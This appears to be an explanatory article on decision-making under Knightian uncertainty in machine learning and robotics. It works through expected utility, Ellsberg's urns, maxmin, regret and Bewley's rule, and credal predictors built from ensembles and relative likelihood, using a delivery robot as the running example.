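# Decision-making under Knightian uncertainty in machine learning and robotics

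## What Knightian uncertainty means for a learning system

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that no single justified probability captures. Someone who bets on a fair coin knows the odds, but someone who bets that a new company will survive for ten years usually doesn't, and any figure they offer is hard to defend against a rather different one. Machines that learn from data face the same problem. A delivery robot may have a thousand logged trips from which to estimate how likely a certain kerb is to stop its wheels, but almost no data on how a crowd will behave at a street festival. It has to move, wait or turn back in both situations. Researchers in this field want robots and learning systems that can recognise when they lack the evidence to justify a probability, and still act sensibly.

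### Risk, uncertainty and the counting of cases

The idea takes its name from the American economist Frank Knight, who set out to explain why businesses make profits in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). If every hazard had a known probability, he argued, firms could insure against it or include it in their costs. Champagne makers, for example, lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the breakage as an expense. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that no one can measure.

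Whether anyone can measure an uncertainty depends mostly on whether there are enough similar cases. For a perfect die, a mathematician can calculate the odds in advance. Nobody can do that for house fires, but insurers can estimate the odds by counting past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few earlier decisions resemble this one. The manufacturer forms an estimate anyway, then estimates how far to trust it. Knight pointed out that this second estimate has the same form as a probability, a fraction between 0 and 1, although it isn't based on a class of similar cases. He did not think the line between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty was sharp, since no group of houses is perfectly uniform and few decisions are entirely without precedent.

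The economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) made a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment*. He treated roulette as calculable and life expectancy as nearly so, but he wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had made a proper calculation. Keynes had argued as early as 1921 that many probabilities have no numerical value. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, interprets these as something close to intervals, so that a person might hold a range such as 0.2 to 0.5 instead of a single number.

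### Expected utility and the two urns

The standard rule for acting on known odds is expected utility. For each action, list the possible outcomes, give each one a number for how good it is (its utility), multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible state of the world, p(s) is the probability of that state, and u(a, s) is the utility of taking a in s. The rule picks the action with the highest expected utility.

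Suppose the robot can take the main road, which always needs 12 minutes, or an alley, which needs 8 minutes when clear and 20 when blocked. Let utility be minus the number of minutes, and let p be the chance of a blockage. The alley's expected utility is then −(8 + 12p), which is better than the main road's −12 whenever p is below one third. If p is estimated at about 0.2 from a thousand logged trips, the alley's expected utility is about −10.4, and the robot should take the alley. But if the robot can justify only a range for p from 0.1 to 0.6, the alley's expected utility lies anywhere between −9.2 and −15.2, and maximizing expected utility gives no answer until somebody picks a value for p.

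A range of probabilities can sometimes be enough to make a decision. If the range had run from 0.1 to 0.3, the alley would have been the better choice at every value in it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls ranges of this kind "bounded uncertainty" in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), and recommends a break-even test where the bounds allow one. A regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having, whatever the probabilities inside the range.

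When the range has values on both sides of the break-even point, one could decide using a private best guess for p, but choices devised by Daniel Ellsberg (1961) in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* suggest that many careful people don't. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A correct bet pays $100 and a wrong one pays nothing. Most people prefer to draw from Urn II whether they are betting on red or black.

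No single probability explains both choices. The preference on red implies that P(red from Urn I) is less than 0.5, and the preference on black implies the same for P(black from Urn I). But the two must add up to 1, since the urn holds no other colour. Risk aversion does not explain the pattern either, because every bet has the same two payoffs. Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for situations like Urn I, where the possible outcomes are known but several probability distributions over them remain plausible. Economists now call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion, although Ellsberg thought the minority who preferred Urn I were no less reasonable.

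His evidence was informal. He put hypothetical bets to economists and statisticians, mostly at seminars, because he wanted people who would think carefully, see which axioms their choices had violated, and decide whether they minded. Leonard Savage, who had formulated the axioms, was among those who kept to choices that violated them. Laboratory experiments from the 1960s onwards found that the pattern was common and systematic.

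None of this proves that a robot should choose the same way. A machine that assigns 0.5 to red in both urns breaks no rule of probability, but it loses the information that one 0.5 comes from a count and the other from ignorance. A set of probabilities preserves this distinction by giving red the single value 0.5 in Urn II and every value from 0 to 1 in Urn I. Maxmin expected utility, which ranks actions by their worst expected result over such a set, then reproduces the majority's choices.

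### When the outcome is missing from the model

Everyone who bets on Urn I knows that the ball will be red or black. An unforeseen situation is one the bettor had not considered, such as drawing a green ball. Sunstein reserves "Knightian uncertainty" for cases with identifiable outcomes, and uses "ignorance" where people cannot even say what might happen. Other writers call both Knightian uncertainty. The wider usage suits robotics because robots encounter both, but the remedies differ enough that it is useful to distinguish ambiguity from unforeseen situations.

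The difference is easiest to see in the Markov decision process (MDP), the model engineers commonly use for step-by-step choice. An MDP has states, actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Solving the MDP yields a policy, which assigns an action to each state so as to maximize the expected total reward. For the delivery robot, a state might be a street corner together with a battery level. The action "go north" might lead to the next corner with probability 0.95 and leave the robot stuck at the kerb with probability 0.05.

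Ambiguity enters when the 0.95 could be anything from 0.8 to 0.99. If a child picks the robot up and carries it into a garden, the problem is different. The model has no state for the garden and no transition for being carried, so it assigns no probability to this event, not even a small or vague one. Widening the range around 0.95 helps with slippery kerbs but not with being carried away. A designer can add a catch-all "something else" state with a probability of 0.001, but planning then requires knowing what each action leads to from that state and how good the result is, and that information is missing.

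*Knightian Uncertainty*, a post on Andrew Jaffe's blog, makes a similar distinction from a Bayesian perspective. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and use Bayes' theorem to revise them as evidence comes in. They can begin this process for an event whose odds are poorly known, but not for one that nobody has thought of, because the theorem requires a probability distribution.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

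Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. This division does not line up with Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, because some aleatoric uncertainty is Knightian and some epistemic uncertainty is risk.

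The uncertainty about a shuffled card lying face down is purely epistemic, because nothing random is left to happen, but each card still has a well-founded probability of 1 in 52. Gusts of wind on a newly opened bridge vary randomly from day to day, but nobody yet knows how often they are strong enough to topple a robot. A bet on Urn I involves both randomness and epistemic uncertainty, since the draw is random and the urn's contents are fixed but unknown.

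| What the robot does not know | Aleatoric or epistemic | Risk, ambiguity or unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a kerb with 1,000 logged crossings will stop it this time | Mostly aleatoric | Risk |
| Which of two wheel types it has, when factory records show 30% have the weaker one | Epistemic | Risk |
| Whether a gust will topple it on a bridge with no wind records | Both | Ambiguity |
| That a child may carry it away | Epistemic, though nothing in the model stands for it | Unforeseen |

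The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what the system can measure. Knight observed that if nature is uniform, dice made alike and thrown alike will fall alike, so even a die looks random only to someone who cannot measure the throw. Similarly, a wind sensor would let the robot measure part of what it had to treat as random on the bridge.

Software often estimates epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, or by keeping a probability distribution over the parameters of a single network. If the program then averages the resulting predictions, it ends up with a single probability and treats ambiguity as risk. Because the separately trained networks also share one list of labels, they can all confidently agree about an object that none of those labels describes.

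### Why a score of 0.97 is not a known risk

The robot's camera sends images to a classifier, a program that assigns labels to images, in this case "clear path", "person" and "vehicle". The classifier learned from example images, and the process that produced them is its training distribution. This includes the streets, the weather, the camera and the share of each label. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained or calibrated on and the data it receives in use. If the developers photographed the town in summer and the robot now drives through snow, the distribution has shifted.

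For a given image, the network first computes a raw score z for each label. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into numbers that look like probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The sum runs over all the labels j. With raw scores of 5 for "clear path", 1 for "person" and 0.5 for "vehicle", the exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1.6, so "clear path" gets 148.4 / 152.8, or about 0.97. Because the formula divides each exponential by the sum of all three, the outputs add up to 1 for any image, including one of wet cement, which fits none of the labels.

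Engineers could turn the classifier's score of 0.97 into something like a known risk by counting how often it is right at that score. Suppose they gather 10,000 fresh images that the classifier scores at about 0.97 and find that it is right on 9,700 of them. They then have a statistical probability of the kind an insurer uses. It applies to a new image only if the classifier's scores match the frequencies and the image resembles the ones the engineers counted. Snow can make a new image differ from those images while the classifier still scores it at 0.97.

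Even without snow, an average can hide differences between conditions. Knight mentions a textbook case in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the population of the United States. This is little evidence of how healthy the place was, since the general population includes infants and the old. Similarly, a classifier that is right 97% of the time overall may be right 99% of the time by day and 85% at dusk, if one image in seven is taken at dusk. Suppose the robot loses 1,000 units of utility by driving into an obstacle, nothing by driving on a clear path, and 40 by stopping to wait. Using the 97% average, it calculates an expected loss of 30 from driving on, so it drives. At dusk the true expected loss is 150, so it should have waited.

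Knight was writing about managers, but the analogy to neural networks is fair. A network's raw confidence score of 0.97 is an estimate in the form of a probability until someone has counted how often predictions with that score are correct.

### The case against the distinction

Many economists and Bayesian statisticians think it is a mistake to distinguish risk from uncertainty. Sunstein quotes Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1976 that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Friedman was following Savage, who had proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency behaves as though they assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected utility. Sunstein also quotes Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley, who called Knight's distinction sterile in 1992. They argued that nobody ever knows a true objective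 probability, so people can only work with degrees of belief.

That argument is partly persuasive for robots. Even a thousand logged crossings of the kerb give a probability for tomorrow's crossing only if someone judges that conditions tomorrow will be like those in the log. Knight himself conceded that a bettor who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to act as if the two colours were equally likely to be drawn.

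Sunstein replies that an observer could infer subjective probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars, strangers and odd noises, but that this would not show that the dogs never face real uncertainty. This seems right, because a probability inferred from a choice need not be well founded. But it leaves open whether a machine would do better with some other rule than by using its best available probability estimate.

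For a machine that must act, the dispute is about what its designers have it store and compute. Standing still is also an action, so the robot cannot abstain. A robot might have to choose between two alleys, each with an estimated 0.2 chance of being blocked, where one estimate comes from a thousand trips and the other from a guess. A Bayesian planner can record the difference by keeping a distribution f(p) over the unknown chance p. For a single trip, however, only the average of that distribution, ∫ p f(p) dp, affects the choice, so the alleys come out equal. Over many trips, the unexplored alley tends to look better because trying it might reveal a reliable short cut. A planner that guards against the worst probability in a set will avoid that alley. Which choice is wiser depends a good deal on whether a bad trip means a ten-minute delay or a collision.

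Friedman's claim also covers only "conceivable" events, which for a robot are the events its designers put into the model. If they left out being carried into a garden, the robot has no probability for it, even if it has one for every state in the model. A Bayesian engineer has as much reason as anyone to want the robot to detect when an event outside its model occurs.

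## Choosing an action when only a set of probabilities is known

Calculating expected utility requires a single probability for each outcome, but a robot must still act when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that use the whole range. These rules can lead to different actions from the same range, so an engineer has to choose a rule as well as a range.

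Even where data are plentiful, a probability may be known only as a range. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, used five medical websites to look up the ten-year risk of heart disease for an imaginary couple, both 70-year-old smokers with the same test results. The estimates ranged from 25% to 53% for the man and from 11% to 27% for the woman. To average the five estimates, the couple would have to weight them, and they have no good basis for choosing the weights.

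### One corridor, three actions

Suppose a robot has to cross a building. The short route goes through a corridor that may be blocked, and the engineers can say only that the probability of a blockage, p, lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The robot can also take a long route that is always open, or stop and ask someone about the corridor, which costs time but avoids the worst result. The payoffs, in units of utility, are:

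| Action | If clear | If blocked | Expected utility | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | −10 | 10 − 20p | 8 | −2 |
| Long route | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask first | 5 | 1 | 5 − 4p | 4.6 | 2.6 |

The range from 0.1 to 0.6 is a simple credal set, a closed and convex set of distributions. It includes its end points and everything between them, and is written C below. Each expected utility is linear in p, so its highest and lowest values lie at the ends of the range, and the last two columns are enough for most of the calculations below.

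A Bayesian who settles on p = 0.2 expects 6 from the short route, 3 from the long one and 4.2 from asking, and so takes the short route. The short route is best for any p below 0.3125, asking is best between 0.3125 and 0.5, and the long route is best above 0.5.

### Rules that score each action

Maxmin expected utility scores an action by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set, and picks the action with the highest score:

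V(a) = min over p in C of EU(a, p)

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its standard form in 1989. In the corridor the scores are −2, 3 and 2.6, so the robot takes the long route. All three actions do their worst at p = 0.6, so a maxmin robot behaves here like a Bayesian who believes that p is 0.6, and the lower end of the range has no effect on its choice.

Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that the best case should count too. His rule mixes the two with a weight α between 0 and 1:

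V(a) = α · min EU(a, p) + (1 − α) · max EU(a, p)

With α = 1 this is maxmin, and with α = 0 it is pure optimism. The short route scores 8 − 10α, asking scores 4.6 − 2α, and the long route scores 3 whatever α is. The robot therefore takes the short route when α is below 0.425, asks when α is between 0.425 and 0.8, and takes the long route when α is above 0.8. Some planning methods let the user set α directly.

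Giving weight to the best case can also lead to a bad choice. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, describes a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods, in which Blaise has no idea which god exists, if any. Following a faith has a payoff of 9 if its god exists, −11 if a different god does and −1 if there is none. A secular life has a payoff of −10 if any god exists and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.5, each faith scores −1 and the secular life −5, so Blaise should pick a faith. But the evidence is the same for every faith, so he might as well pick at random. With 40 faiths, a random pick has an expected payoff of −10.5 if some god exists and −1 if none does, which is worse than the secular life in both cases. Nehring concludes that the hope attached to any single faith was unfounded. A robot facing 40 unexplored doors makes the same mistake if it gives weight to the best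 case for each door separately.

Minimax regret asks how much the robot could lose by not having known p. For each p, take the expected utility of the best action at that p and subtract the expected utility of the action chosen. The score is the largest such gap, and the lowest score wins:

R(a) = max over p in C of [max over b of EU(b, p) − EU(a, p)]

At p = 0.1 the best available value is 8, so the long route has a regret of 5 and asking has a regret of 3.4. At p = 0.6 the best is 3, so the short route has a regret of 5 and asking has a regret of 0.4. The largest regret is 5 for either route and 3.4 for asking, so the robot asks. It would also ask under the other common version of the rule, in which engineers measure regret against the best the robot could do if it knew whether the corridor was blocked.

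Under minimax regret, adding an action that is not chosen can change the choice among the others. Suppose the robot has a fourth option, fetching a tow cart, which has a utility of 20 if the corridor is blocked and −10 if it is clear. At p = 0.6 the cart has an expected utility of 8, which raises the regret of asking to 5.4 and leaves the largest regret of the long route at 5. The cart has a regret of 15 at p = 0.1, so the robot does not choose it, but it now takes the long route instead of asking. Many theorists count this dependence on unchosen options against the rule. Nehring thinks some such dependence is legitimate, because a robust choice is one that a person can defend against the particular alternatives available.

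The smooth ambiguity rule, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses every value of p instead of just the extremes. It needs a second-order probability μ(p), which describes how plausible each p is, and an increasing function φ applied to the expected utilities before averaging:

V(a) = Σ μ(p) · φ(EU(a, p))

If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility with the average p. If φ is concave, a loss in expected utility at one p counts for more than an equal gain at another. A convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−λx)/λ, where a larger λ means more aversion to ambiguity.

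Suppose the engineers assign probability 0.8 to p = 0.1 and probability 0.2 to p = 0.6, so the average p is 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the short route is equivalent to a sure payoff of about 1.2, asking to about 4.0, and the long route to 3, so the robot asks. It takes the short route, like the Bayesian, when λ is below roughly 0.18, and the long route, as under maxmin, when λ is above about 4.

Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* shows that the same scores come from a softened worst case. An action's score is the lowest value, over all reweightings of the baseline weights μ, of its expected utility plus a penalty for moving away from μ. The penalty is a constant ξ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The worst reweighting multiplies each μ(p) by e^(−EU(a, p)/ξ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so it is more pessimistic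 for actions that risk a larger loss. With ξ = 2, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the weight on p = 0.6 rises from 20% to about 97% when the robot evaluates the short route, but only to about 40% when it evaluates asking.

Smooth and penalised rules are easier to tune than maxmin, but they need a probability μ for every value of p, and someone who could justify those probabilities would face little ambiguity. Gilboa and Marinacci similarly object that the rule requires a probability over a much larger space than that of the original problem.

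### Rules that can leave several actions standing

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a filter he called E-admissibility, which an action passes if it is the best available under at least one p in C. All three actions pass in the corridor, because C contains values below 0.3125, between 0.3125 and 0.5, and above 0.5. The engineers' evidence therefore does not settle which action is best, and the robot needs another rule to choose one.

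Under Truman Bewley's 1986 rule, one action beats another only if its expected utility is at least as high at every p in C. In the corridor, no action beats any other, since each pair of lines crosses somewhere inside the range. Bewley added that the decision maker should keep the default, whatever they would have done anyway, until some alternative beats it. If the robot normally takes the long route, it keeps taking it. If new measurements narrow the range to between 0.1 and 0.3, the short route has the highest expected utility throughout, and the robot switches.

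The two tests can give different results. Suppose asking were worth only 4 if the corridor was clear and 1 if it was blocked. It would then beat the long route for p below about 0.33 and the short route for p above about 0.35. Asking would pass the pairwise comparison, because neither route would beat it across the whole range, but it would fail E-admissibility, because it would not be the best of the three at any p.

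| Rule | Short | Long | Ask | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, p = 0.2 | 6 | 3 | 4.2 | Short route |
| Maxmin | −2 | 3 | 2.6 | Long route |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 3.4 | Asks |
| Minimax regret (lowest wins) | 5 | 5 | 3.4 | Asks |
| Smooth, λ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 | 4.0 | Asks |
| E-admissibility | Passes | Passes | Passes | Undecided |
| Bewley | Unbeaten | Unbeaten | Unbeaten | Keeps its default |

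Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, observes that few people object to Bewley's comparisons when they rank one action above another, since an action that looks worse under every plausible probability is hard to defend. The dispute is about what to do when they don't. Keeping the default makes sense for a robot only if somebody has checked that the default is safe. A robot whose default is the short route would keep taking it under this rule, even though p might be 0.6.

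One way to choose between actions that Bewley's comparison leaves unranked is to use maxmin. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2010), by Gilboa and three co-authors, gives axioms under which the two rules use the same set of probabilities. Bewley's comparison identifies the preferences that the evidence supports, and maxmin completes them when a choice has to be made.

### The axiom that maxmin gives up

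Savage's case for a single probability rests on his axioms, so anyone who uses maxmin must reject at least one of them. Maxmin weakens the Sure-Thing Principle. Under this principle, if two actions have the same result whenever a certain event occurs, that result should not affect the choice between them.

Suppose a parcel is on shelf A with probability 1/3 and otherwise on shelf B or C, with unknown probabilities for each. A robot can check either A or B, but not both, and earns a reward of 1 if anybody finds the parcel. Checking A has an expected reward of 1/3, while the expected reward of checking B could be as low as 0, so under maxmin the robot checks A. Now suppose a colleague will check C whichever shelf the robot chooses. If the robot checks A, the expected reward could be as low as 1/3, but if it checks B, the expected reward is exactly 2/3. Under maxmin the robot switches to B,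 although the colleague adds the same chance of finding the parcel to both options. One of Ellsberg's urn problems has this structure. Many people find the switch sensible, because the colleague's help removes the ambiguity from checking B and adds it to checking A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler stated their axioms in a slightly different setting, where an action's result can itself be a lottery with known odds. This allows actions to be mixed, for example by tossing a fair coin to choose between two. Independence, the counterpart of the Sure-Thing Principle in this setting, requires that if f is better than g, then a mixture of f with any third action h is better than the same mixture of g with h. Maxmin requires this only when h is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state of the world.

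A bet shows why the full independence axiom is too strong for someone who dislikes ambiguity. The bet costs $0.50 and pays $1.10 for correctly guessing the toss of a coin. The coin is biased 60/40, but the bettor doesn't know which way. Guessing heads has an expected payout of $0.66 if the coin favours heads and $0.44 if it favours tails, and guessing tails has the same two values in reverse. If the bettor uses a second, fair coin to choose the guess, the expected payout is $0.55 either way, so the mixture hedges against the unknown bias. Independence implies that a bettor who is indifferent between heads and tails must also be indifferent between tails and the mixture, and so can't prefer the hedge. Maxmin includes a replacement axiom, uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good actions is at least as good as either one.

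Maxmin keeps the other standard axioms. Preferences are complete (any two actions can be ranked) and transitive, an action that does at least as well in every state is at least as good, and small changes in probability do not cause jumps in value. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that someone's preferences satisfy all of these axioms if and only if they fit maxmin for some utility function and some credal set, and that this set is unique. The set contains only one probability exactly when full independence holds. Bewley's rule instead keeps independence and gives up completeness.

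### The case against maxmin

Gilboa and Marinacci, who are sympathetic to these rules, admit that maxmin can seem "almost paranoid". It evaluates each action as if an opponent saw the robot's choice and then set p to do the most damage. With the biased coin, the imagined opponent sets the chance of heads to 0.4 if the bettor guesses heads and to 0.6 if the bettor guesses tails. No single belief about the coin matches both values, and the calculation is the same even if the coin has already landed. If nothing in the corridor or the coin reacts to the choice, there is no such opponent, and a system that plans against one gives up payoffs.

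Maxmin also does not guard against bad outcomes in general. It ranks actions by their expected utility under the worst probability in the set, so it does not penalize wild gambles at known odds. A fourth action with a known 1% chance of gaining 1,400 and a 99% chance of losing 10 would have an expected utility of 4.1 with no ambiguity, so under maxmin the robot would prefer it to the long route's certain 3. Engineers who want to avoid disasters have to build that aversion into the utilities, whatever rule they use.

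A maxmin bettor can also turn down good bets. If the bettor must name heads or tails outright, either guess has a worst-case expected payout of $0.44 against a price of $0.50, so the bettor declines. Yet at every probability in the set, one of the two guesses has an expected payout of at least $0.55. Declining is therefore never the best action, so it fails E-admissibility. Minimax regret also leads the bettor to decline, because the largest regret is $0.16 for declining and $0.22 for either guess.

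Allowing a randomised guess fixes this example. The mixture gains an expected $0.05 at every probability in the set, so a maxmin bettor takes it, as does someone who follows Bewley's rule and declines by default. However, this depends on when the bettor calculates the minimum. Before the fair coin lands, the minimum expected payout is $0.55. Once it has landed and committed the bettor to "heads", the minimum is $0.44, and a maxmin bettor who recalculates would pull out. This is part of a wider problem with revising plans after new evidence, which a robot can avoid by sticking to its original plan. Randomising doesn't help a maxmin robot in the corridor, because p = 0.6 is bad for both the short route and asking, so neither hedges the other.

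A third complaint is that engineers have too much freedom in choosing the set. Under maxmin, if the upper limit on p is 0.49, the corridor robot asks, but if it is 0.51, the robot takes the long route, and few data sets could justify one figure over the other. A very cautious engineer might set the range from 0 to 1. Hill points out that a maxmin bettor with this range would rather bet on drawing the only black ball from an urn of 100 than bet on black from an urn of unknown mix. No prize would be large enough for the bettor to pay even a cent for the second bet.

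Hill also doubts that the set represents only a person's beliefs. Among people with the same utilities who follow maxmin, one is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when the first person's set contains the second's. A wide set could therefore reflect poor evidence or a strong aversion to uncertainty, and choices alone do not show which. This is a practical problem when one team estimates the probabilities and another decides how much caution the public deserves.

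In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), the best-known attack on the whole approach, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein deny that Ellsberg's choices are rational responses to ambiguity. They argue that anyone who accepts these choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as paying attention to sunk costs or avoiding information. Those problems arise mainly when decisions unfold over time. The two also question what these models call "beliefs". Nehring quotes their suggestion that ambiguity aversion amounts to caution about things that "do not exist". Their worry seems to be that if a probability is only a degree of belief, there is no correct one to be unsure about. This objection is weaker in robotics than in economics. How often a corridor is blocked, for example, is a fact about the building that the engineers may not have measured.

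### What can be said in reply

Choosing a single probability is arbitrary too. A Bayesian robot switches from taking the short route to asking when its estimate of p moves from 0.31 to 0.32, and an engineer with little data can't defend that difference any better than the one between 0.49 and 0.51. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009) that when people lack the information to form a probability, admitting so is more rational than pretending otherwise. They think rationality must balance internal consistency against having reasons for one's beliefs, and that Savage's axioms deal only with consistency. Al-Najjar and Weinstein partly agree, accepting in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes a belief reasonable. Savage was uneasy as well. In a 1957 letter quoted by Hansen and Sargent, he told the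 philosopher Karl Popper that he would gladly adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness, "but I despair of finding one".

The coin bet is also unusually favourable to the Bayesian. Heads and tails are symmetrical, so 0.5 is an obvious compromise, and at that value either guess is worth taking. Gilboa and Marinacci note that most real problems lack such symmetry. The engineers can't justify giving "blocked" and "clear" a probability of one half each just because there are two possibilities. They know too much about the building to treat the two as interchangeable, but they still can't settle on another number.

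Defenders of maxmin can also say that the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is whichever one reproduces a person's choices, so it may be much narrower than the evidence allows. A bold person who knows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.6 might act as though it were between 0.1 and 0.3. This answers the charge of paranoia for economists who infer the set from behaviour, but not for an engineer who calculates the set from data and then takes the minimum over all of it.

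That engineer would do better with a less extreme rule, such as Hurwicz's weight, the smooth rule or the penalised minimum, which all lie between the Bayesian rule and maxmin. Hill favours another approach, in which the decision maker holds several nested sets of probabilities, narrow ones for judgements held with little confidence and wide ones for judgements held with a lot. The stakes determine which set to use. A robot carrying laundry might treat p as lying between 0.15 and 0.25 and take the short route, while the same robot carrying blood for a transfusion might use the full range from 0.1 to 0.6. Ordinary maxmin cannot adjust to the stakes in this way, because multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number never changes its choice. Hill's method also separates belief, described by the nested sets, from caution, described by how the stakes map onto them. Someone still has to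 choose that mapping, but a hospital could reasonably do so.

Finally, some environments do respond to the agent. A stranger who offers a bet on a biased coin may know which way it leans and offer only the losing side. A Bayesian can allow for this by treating the offer as evidence, and would then decline for the same reason as a maxmin bettor. But the Bayesian needs a probability that the stranger is cheating and some idea of how, whereas the worst-case calculation requires only the limits of what the stranger can do. Thieves who watch a delivery robot's route, or attackers who study its software, are real opponents rather than imaginary ones, so the order of moves matters. If the stranger can swap coins after hearing the guess, a bettor who announces "heads" can count on an expected $0.44. A bettor who chooses by tossing a fair coin, and hides the guess until the stranger has committed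 to a coin, can count on an expected $0.55.

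## Learning a set of probabilities from data

In the corridor example, the engineers supplied the range from 0.1 to 0.6. Engineers can't supply a new range for each of the thousands of camera images a robot classifies in a day, so the trained model has to produce it. Such a model, called a credal predictor, outputs a credal set for each input instead of a single distribution.

Engineers usually describe a credal set by its lower and upper probabilities. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of "clear path" is therefore 1 minus the lower probability of "not a clear path". If the set contains only one distribution, the lower and upper probabilities of each event are equal.

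Researchers have not settled on one way to build the set. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty in machine learning, lists several, including ensembles, Bayesian networks with more than one prior, networks that output intervals directly, and likelihood-based methods. Most of the experiments below use ensembles or likelihood-based methods.

### Disagreement between networks

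The simplest method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and keep all their predictions. Suppose three networks look at a picture of wet cement:

| | Clear path | Person | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Network 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Network 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Lower and upper | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.06 to 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.20 |

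The credal set is the convex hull of the three predictions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) explains that the lower and upper probabilities of any event are the lowest and highest probabilities that the networks give it, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the values it combines.

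Some methods keep only the intervals in the last row. This loses information, since the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) fits all three intervals but is not a weighted average of the three predictions.

The width of the hull also depends on how many networks the engineers train, since an extra network can widen it but never narrow it. Some engineers discard the predictions furthest from the centre, but the hull itself doesn't determine how many to discard. In one experiment, *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) drops 8 of 20 networks to balance the size of the set against its chance of containing the truth.

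### Keeping every model that explains the data

Relative likelihood gives a clearer reason for including a model. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Dividing this by the likelihood of the best-fitting model gives the relative likelihood, a number between 0 and 1. The engineer picks a cutoff α and keeps every model whose relative likelihood is at least α, so a lower cutoff gives a wider set.

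The simplest case is a robot that has crossed a ramp k times without crashing. If the crash probability is p, the chance of k clean crossings is (1 − p)^k. The best-fitting value is p = 0, which gives the data a probability of 1, so the relative likelihood of p is also (1 − p)^k. Keeping every p with (1 − p)^k ≥ α gives a range from 0 to

1 − α^(1/k)

With a cut of 0.05, the crash probability could be as high as 0.26 after ten clean crossings and 0.03 after a hundred. If it were higher than 0.26, ten clean crossings in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The choice of cut makes a large difference:

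| Clean crossings | Upper limit, cut 0.05 | Cut 0.15 | Cut 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

If the robot crashes once in ten crossings, the best-fitting crash probability is 0.1. Keeping every probability whose likelihood is at least 0.05 times that of the best fit gives a range from about 0.002 to 0.45.

A neural network has millions of parameters, so nobody can list all the networks whose relative likelihood is high enough. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) approximates this set with an ensemble whose members stop training early, at different levels of relative likelihood. This takes a lot of computation, and Hofman, Löhr and colleagues note in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) that the members tend to cluster near the best fit.

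Their own method needs only one trained network. It adds a constant t to the raw score of one label, such as "clear path", for every training image, and finds how far t can move in each direction before the relative likelihood falls below the cut. It then adds the lowest and highest allowed values of t to that label's raw score for the new image. If t could range from −1 to 1, the robot's earlier score of 0.97 for "clear path" would become a range from 0.93 to 0.99.

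Because the method needs only the raw scores, Hofman and colleagues could apply it to CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. CLIP misclassified a photograph of a ship in dry dock, but the credal set had wide intervals, with the highest for ship, truck and automobile. The method's weakness is that it sets the permitted shift from the training images alone, so the shift is the same for a familiar street as for one covered in snow.

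### Counting the evidence near a new image

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) makes the width depend on how many training images resemble the new one. It compares images by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes just before assigning labels. Images that the network treats as similar have embeddings close together.

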